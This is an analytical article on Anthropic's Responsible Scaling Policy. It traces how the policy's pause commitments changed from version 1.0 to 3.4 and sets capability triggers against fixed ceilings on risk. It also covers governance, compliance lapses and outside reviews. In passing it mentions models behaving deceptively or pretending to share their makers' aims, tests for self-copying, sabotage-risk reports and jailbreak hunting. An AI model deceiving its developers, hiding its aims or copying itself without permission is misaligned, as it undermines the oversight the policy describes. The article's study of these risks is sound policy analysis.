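# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: conditional pauses and fixed limits on AI risk

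## What the policy is and how its pause promise has changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that sets out how Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, will manage catastrophic risks from those models. "Scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023, borrowing the design from a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were developing at the time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

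The policy covers only the most extreme risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as the risk of large-scale devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such figures. It uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which sounds like a higher bar. Neither definition includes a probability, so both leave open how likely Anthropic may let such harm become.

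Three terms recur in arguments about the policy. Absolute risk is the total risk that a developer's models pose once its safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose three companies each sell a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, all with equally weak safeguards. Each company's absolute risk is high, but its marginal risk is small because an attacker could use one of the other two models. A fixed risk ceiling is a maximum level of risk, set in advance, that a developer may not exceed regardless of the benefits or what its rivals do. Such a ceiling would stop all three companies, even though each could argue that its marginal risk is small enough to justify continuing.

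### How an if-then rule works

Anthropic built the RSP from if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or stop." It has put the rule on biological weapons into practice more fully than any other.

The "if" is a described level of ability. In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To apply it, Anthropic imagines attackers with money, up to a year to work and no specialist training, and asks how much further they would get with full access to the model than with only the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice, and it does not publish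 its list of the specific abilities that worry it.

The "then" is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a name Anthropic adapted from laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 covers both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. To meet the misuse standard, Anthropic has to show that its defences hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, including attempts by hired experts to break them (red-teaming). Theft matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. ASL-3 security must therefore keep out criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, though not a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. The weaker standard, ASL-2, only has to stop most opportunistic attackers.

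Anthropic tests for the dangerous ability on versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse, because a thief could remove that training. A model that refuses every question about pathogens can therefore still cross the threshold. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) says the rule pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

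### The pause clause of 2023

In version 1.0, in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" and part of a set of protocols that the company was adopting unilaterally.

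To carry out the promise, Anthropic would test a model for the next level's warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests to trip at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would arise. A model that narrowly passed one round of tests could then grow at most fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the danger point.

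If a test tripped and the security measures for the next level were not ready, training had to stop first and the analysis came second. What followed depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training. Amendments needed the approval of the board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside the company's management.
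- If the model really was close to the next level, training stayed off until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already overshot, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once, and its leaders had to consider deleting them.

A separate clause required Anthropic to stop offering a model to new customers, and to check existing uses for emergencies, if the model turned out to be more capable than tests had shown after it went on sale. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

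### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and kept the promise in a broader form. Anthropic described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The new version also changed much of how the policy worked.

The 2023 text had combined the abilities that call for stronger protection with the protection itself. The new version separated them into Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards. More importantly, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance. It now had to make an affirmative case, a written argument with evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove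 too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

The change put the burden of proof on the company, which is stricter than waiting for a warning sign. But it also relied more on judgment, because an argument has no pass mark that gives every reader the same answer. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made that judgment. They told the board and the LTBT about a decision to go ahead before acting on it, but didn't need approval from either.

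The pause itself became narrower. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company first had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap sufficed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. For models still in training, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", but only once they matched or surpassed the model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic said the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop first and investigate afterwards if a model crossed a test threshold, so a good part of the softening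 that critics date to 2026 was already in the text by late 2024.

Two smaller revisions followed, and both repeat the 2024 promise word for word. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (31 March 2025) added a weapons threshold for moderately resourced state programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security must stop.

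### Version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which no longer contains the general promise to hold back a model until risks are acceptable. The new policy centres on a table that lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do about each one regardless of what others do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic will "strive to advance" these industry-wide recommendations, but it does not commit to following them alone.

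For the biological-weapons threshold, the last two columns are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects these to satisfy its own recommendation for the industry. The columns differ more for the automated R&D threshold, which concerns AI that takes over AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. If the normal yearly gain is a factor of 9, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a doubled pace would yield 9 × 9, or 81. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by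 a leading state could not exploit the models for a catastrophe. Its own plan consists of research projects on security, closer logging of its internal AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and published reports.

Many of those plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that would match all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" in meeting it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026.

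The other new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the LTBT must approve it as well.

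| Version | In force from | Trigger | Who decides | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | A model trips a test specified in advance | The test result; the board approves changes to the policy | Pause training, then analyse; no restart until the next level's security is in place |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | No adequate case that a model is far enough below a Capability Threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stopgaps first; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equal or stronger models until security is ready |
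| 3.0 to 3.4 | 24 February 2026 | Thresholds guide the plans; a Risk Report falls due every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk is central | No general duty to pause; duties to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. It reworded the automated R&D threshold in version 3.1 (2 April 2026) and again in version 3.4 (8 July), where it admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

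Version 3.4 is the latest published text as of early December 2026, but it may soon be replaced. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a share-sale filing of 2 November stated that Anthropic was considering a revision to keep the development of frontier (most advanced) models under human control. On 10 November, the company told investors it had determined that the automated R&D threshold was met, based on the models it expects to build (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described further voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

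### What "acceptable" meant

In explaining the version 3 rewrite, Anthropic says the earlier policy committed the company to "reduce our models' absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whether or not other developers did the same. Safeguards were required only once a model reached a threshold, but after that, rivals' conduct was not supposed to excuse Anthropic from applying them.

The description fits version 1.0 well. In that version, Anthropic measured risk against a world with search engines and textbooks but without other companies' language models. Anthropic said this was to avoid a race to the bottom, so that danger from a rival's model would not make the same danger acceptable in Claude. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have to consult governments and make its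 case in public as far as possible.

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic considered what it would do if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic was therefore already reasoning about marginal risk sixteen months before version 3. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, and they fault Anthropic for letting people believe otherwise. In their reading, the starting point changed in 2026. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could loosen if rivals lagged, and it now starts with weaker ones that it tightens if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead.

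No version of the policy puts a number on "acceptable" risk. The 2024 text sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no limit on expected deaths. Anthropic intended the Required Safeguards to bring risk down to acceptable levels, so in practice an acceptable risk was whatever remained once ASL-3 was in place. Anthropic also wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits" in choosing those safeguards, a trade-off that a fixed limit would rule out. An outsider could therefore ask whether ASL-3 was in place, but could not check the remaining risk against a stated limit.

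Version 3 makes the weighing public but does not put a number on the risk. On its list of versions, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. It says that expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

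## Setting the limit: capability thresholds or a fixed ceiling on risk

Within six weeks of version 1.0, critics objected to Anthropic's preference for describing its limits in words rather than numbers. In October 2023, two people close to the policy and one specialist in risk management argued in public about what should make an AI developer stop. Supporters of if-then rules want developers to stop when a model reaches a specified ability, because testers can look for that ability. Their critics want a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, because the public bears that risk whatever the model can do. The dispute is still open. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to urge Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

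### The case for triggers

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, defended it to campaigners for an immediate halt to AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an if-then rule. He thought a call to pause without such a condition was too "nebulous" for anyone to adopt.

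Hubinger's plan relied on the difference between capabilities evaluations and safety evaluations. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. Hubinger thought careful testers could already do this reliably if they first trained the model further on the task. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would in fact try, and nobody knew how to do that well. Developers of weak models would therefore only need to show that a model lacked the dangerous ability. Developers of models that might be able to seize control from humans would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, or else stop scaling. Hubinger wanted the policies to openly leave the details of that requirement unspecified until later research could supply them.

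He also had political reasons. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up future gains more readily than present ones. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept the rule, since it will never restrict them if they are right.

A commenter who returned to the post in early 2025 thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies. The commenter doubted that any company would pause alone until it had reached a reasonable level of safety, and noted that Anthropic had still not written its requirements for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. Hubinger replied that government regulation was the second step in his plan, so both thought the rule needed the force of law.

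Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reached the same design from a much more pessimistic view of the risk. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced systems soon and on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a global pause that covered chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. Since most people did not, he worried about getting only a partial pause. A ban on large training runs alone, for instance, would let chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress could jump when the ban ended.

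Karnofsky considered if-then rules a "robustly good compromise" because people who think the danger is remote or small can still agree that certain conditions would justify a pause. Campos, the risk-management specialist in the October debate, replied that they were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. His objection is fair, because someone who already thinks current models are too dangerous to scale gets nothing from a rule that would require a pause only later.

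Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by the time he published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the fullest account of the idea. In both pieces he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. He has since joined Anthropic, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on the design of the RSP. The main defenders of the design therefore have a stake in the company that uses it, which is a reason to check their arguments against those of outsiders.

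The 2024 paper describes one trigger in detail. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The trigger is a model that can advise this person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The ideal test would be to let such people try, but nobody can do that safely, so testers use substitutes that range from laboratory work with harmless materials to written questions about biology. Most of these are easier than making the weapon, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the trigger. To leave a margin, a developer can act when the tests suggest that the trigger is near.

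Karnofsky conceded that testers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and that many current tests might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also thought if-then rules were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he responded to those who wanted a mature method first by arguing that releasing a method early and revising it repeatedly might be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace.

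If the trigger for a pause can be revised, whoever writes it can keep placing it just beyond the latest model. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what trigger a careful person would have written in 2020. One plausible trigger was an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its makers' aims. Models have since done that or come close, so by this argument developers should already have paused. A defender could answer that the 2020 trigger was a poor guess and that people have learned since. Because the history fits both accounts, an outsider needs a standard that stays fixed while the tests change to tell learning from backsliding. A stated limit on risk could provide one.

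### The case for a ceiling

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, and had spent several months studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he described how those industries manage risk. An operator first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and adds safeguards until the estimates fall below the limit. Campos objected that Anthropic had skipped the first step. It tested for abilities, which he considered symptoms of risk, without saying how much risk it would accept.

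Version 1.0 called a model at the ASL-3 level "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was as low as 1 in 1,000, and he found the other two figures alarming. If a model did survive on its own, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

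Campos took his second example from ARC Evals, whose framework Anthropic had borrowed. ARC Evals proposed a trigger at the point where AI lets most people with a life-sciences degree match specialists at developing a bioweapon. Campos asked why it should be most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable. He argued that the choice is arbitrary without a criterion such as "0.1% chance of killing >1% of humans", which would settle the question.

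Campos also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the true risk. A year and a half of ASL-3 models without disaster doesn't settle the question either, because that outcome would be likely whether the yearly risk were 1% or one in a million.

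Other industries do set such numbers. As Campos notes, the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes a comparison with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British regulators treat a nuclear plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and they call the risk broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

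Campos accepts that engineers understand reactors better than anyone understands large language models. He takes this as a reason for more caution, because the less a developer understands its system, the less right it has to call the system safe. He points out that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to count, but they made estimates anyway and improved with practice. The comparison is limited, since a reactor has one purpose and a known set of parts, while people can use a language model for almost anything.

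A commenter under his post also replied, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient but not that this was the real disagreement. The commenter thought that putting weak rules into law now would make stronger ones easier to pass later, whereas Campos expected dangerous systems to arrive before anyone revised the rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, a supporter of the policies recalls a similar hope that governments would treat company policies as a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong, though the policies might be the best anyone could get if it turned out weak.

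In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the size of AI risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. He says developers can never reduce the risk to exactly zero, but they can make it "very small". This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero risk, but it doesn't answer Campos, because the risk from a reactor also depends on how people build and run it, and regulators still set a limit on that risk.

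SaferAI has turned the critique into scores, but its two published rounds of ratings cover only versions of Anthropic's policy earlier than version 3. It first rated the companies in October 2024, the month version 2.0 took effect, and a staff member complained that the new text replaced precise definitions with general descriptions. The July 2025 round, which Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), covered frameworks published that year, so for Anthropic it must concern version 2.1 or 2.2. SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for leaving a principle out of the framework to 100% for exemplary practice. Anthropic received 35%, which was lower than its first-round score but still the highest in the round. SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

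*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 4% for risk tolerance because the company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word. The raters accept that the science is young, but argue that the developer will operate with some tolerance for risk whether or not it writes one down, so it should state the one it is using.

Campos and colleagues proposed a full alternative in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says it adapts established practice from nuclear power and aviation. The developer first states its risk tolerance. From that, it works out pairs of targets, each matching a level of capability with how well the safeguards must perform to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. The scheme still uses capability thresholds, but the developer has to derive them from the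 risk tolerance.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people could use a model to build a catastrophic weapon. Each year, 1% of them try, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards may let through only 0.02% of the attempts (0.0001 ÷ 0.5), so they must stop 99.98%. If the chance of success is 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected number of successes without safeguards falls from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, and the safeguards must stop 99.8%.

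| Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected catastrophes a year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 99.98% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 98% |

The first two rows look alike, but one allows 1 attempt in 5,000 to succeed and the other allows 1 in 500. This difference affects how much testing the safeguards need. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 5,000 succeeds, testers would need about 15,000 realistic attacks with no successes, compared with about 1,500 for a limit of 1 in 500.

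The last row differs from the second only in how many people try, which no test of the model can measure. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A developer that calculates its own ceiling therefore has to guess at one of the most important inputs, though a figure like 99.98% can make the guess look rigorous. If the developer is wrong by a factor of ten on each of the three inputs, all in the same direction, its estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

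A capability threshold requires the same judgment, but nobody has to explain the reasoning behind it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. The matching recommendation for the industry is to make a strong argument that such people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Somebody at Anthropic has to decide whether a rise in the chance of success from 0.5% to 5% is significant, and the answer ought to depend on how many people would try. A critic can propose replacing the 1% in the example with 0.1%, but has no comparable way to dispute "significantly".

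A numerical trigger helps only if it reflects the risk to the public, which depends on the number of attackers as well as each attacker's chance of success. Karnofsky's illustrative trigger, a chance of success above 10%, accounts only for the latter. The model in the first row gives its users a 5% chance, so it would not reach the trigger unless the safety margin caught it, even though it would cause a catastrophe every two years on average.

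The example also leaves open whether the ceiling applies to total risk or only to the risk a model adds. If the same 10 attempts would each have a 0.1% chance of success without any AI, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times the ceiling, before the developer had released anything. For dangers that AI makes worse but did not create, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the added, or marginal, risk. This again raises the question of whether the baseline should include rivals' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little to a moving baseline while total risk rises unnoticed.

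### Using a ceiling to place the thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, all at GovAI, accept the principle behind a ceiling on risk but doubt that anyone can apply one directly yet. They recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, use that limit to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds for day-to-day decisions. To set a threshold from the limit, a company maps the ways a model could lead to harm, such as the steps from a first question about a pathogen to the pathogen's release. It then estimates how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

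One advantage of a fixed ceiling on risk is that it helps a company treat different dangers consistently. If the company measures the risks of both cyberattacks and bioweapons in expected deaths or dollars, it can see whether it is far stricter about one than the other, which it may never notice with separately worded capability thresholds. Stating the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable.

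A fixed limit on risk, however, gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no single assessor controls the result. One would estimate how much a model helps an attacker to plan, another how much it helps to obtain materials, and so on through to release. Regulators could also check the figures or produce their own. These measures would not make the estimates reliable, so Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That discretion resembles the wiggle room Campos complained about.

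Other industries also show how much judgment goes into setting a ceiling. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The range of hazards a limit covers matters as much as the number. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. An AI developer free to draw its own categories could split one large risk into ten small ones and keep each under the limit. The authors conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

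Anthropic has not stated a limit on risk. In version 3.4 of its policy, it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for strong arguments, but admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as one. It would prefer to have third parties judge the arguments. Those judges would still need to know how much risk an argument has to rule out. A company could publish a provisional figure for that, with its assumptions, long before it could trust the figure enough to base decisions on it.

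### Banning conduct outright

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, proposes bans rather than a limit on the level of risk. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no one may do with AI or let AI do, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without human permission. Under such a ban, a developer could not justify a violation by arguing that the probability of harm is low, that the benefits are large, or that a rival has already violated the ban.

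Red lines work best for conduct that people can specify in advance and are able to give up. They fit the biological case less well, because the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen also helps someone make a vaccine. The appeal's examples include a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. Under a strict reading, the model in the worked example could not be deployed even with safeguards that stop 99.98% of attempts, because a few could still get through. Under a looser reading, somebody has to decide how much help counts as facilitating. A capability threshold that uses the word "significantly" requires the same judgment without making it explicit.

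## Judging whether a threshold is crossed and safeguards suffice

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, decide what counts as significant help and whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Together they approve each Risk Report. Both co-founded Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so both have a financial reason not to find a model too dangerous to use.

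The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have to approve a Risk Report only if its argument relies heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The AI commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT did not request a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. Zinner says Anthropic plans to make Risk Reports subject to external review once it reaches the automated R&D threshold. Employees who suspect a violation can use an internal reporting channel, which Anthropic widened in February 2026 to allow informal inquiries.

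### The lapses of the first year

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. Anthropic reported four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late, which it said gave its teams time to get better performance out of the model.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous clause required an amendment.
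- Some tests left out basic ways to bring out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

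The missing safety margin matters more than the three-day delay, which is trivial. Version 1.0 allowed fourfold growth between rounds of tests, which was safe only with such a margin, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since outsiders were unlikely to find it. But it also judged its own breaches harmless and then loosened one of the rules it had broken.

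### ASL-3 as a precaution

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used the stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Version 2.0 of the policy was supposed to work this way, with stricter safeguards applied when Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a burden before anyone could prove the danger.

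Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with access to Anthropic's systems who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a revision Anthropic called minor. One could see this as a small clarification about attackers that no company can yet stop. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it in time for the launch. Under either reading, Anthropic was free to change its own standard about a week before it had to meet it.

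Anthropic can also misjudge whether a safeguard is working. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the result as a quiet, retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, its judgment that the safeguards sufficed relied partly on an incomplete protection.

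### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Version 2.1 introduced a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

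In 2025, doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was enough for Anthropic to apply the safeguards. Anthropic also had doubts about the later model in 2026, but concluded that it was below the threshold and wrote a voluntary sabotage report, which covered much of what the rule would have required. But version 2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could make the case that the model was below it, and a subjective assessment is a weak basis for such a case. Version 3.0 replaced the rule two weeks later.

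METR (formerly ARC Evals), the nonprofit whose framework Anthropic had borrowed in 2023, examined the company's reasoning about the same model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

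On that evidence alone, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. After Anthropic planned corrections, METR prepared an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which it still found the argument inadequate. In the original review, METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers.

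### What "twice as fast" means

Version 3.0 covered that possibility with the automated R&D threshold, which Anthropic has since reworded twice. The original wording described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either models improving twice as fast or researchers getting twice as much done. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the change did not significantly alter the policy.

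The choice mattered because Anthropic was reporting around that time that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Taken at face value, that figure would have put Anthropic well past a threshold based on productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the figure, at least if it means that every part of the job goes four times as fast.

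Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the two measures differ so much. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. In the policy's illustration, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain from a factor of 9 to a factor of 81. If computing power still contributes only its usual factor of 3, better methods must contribute a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

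Researchers need both labour and chips for experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so tripling the output with the same chips takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Her own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy ideas faster when they work faster. A company could therefore make its staff several times more productive and still not double the pace.

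The July revision, version 3.4, set out the comparison in more detail. As Zinner describes it, Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

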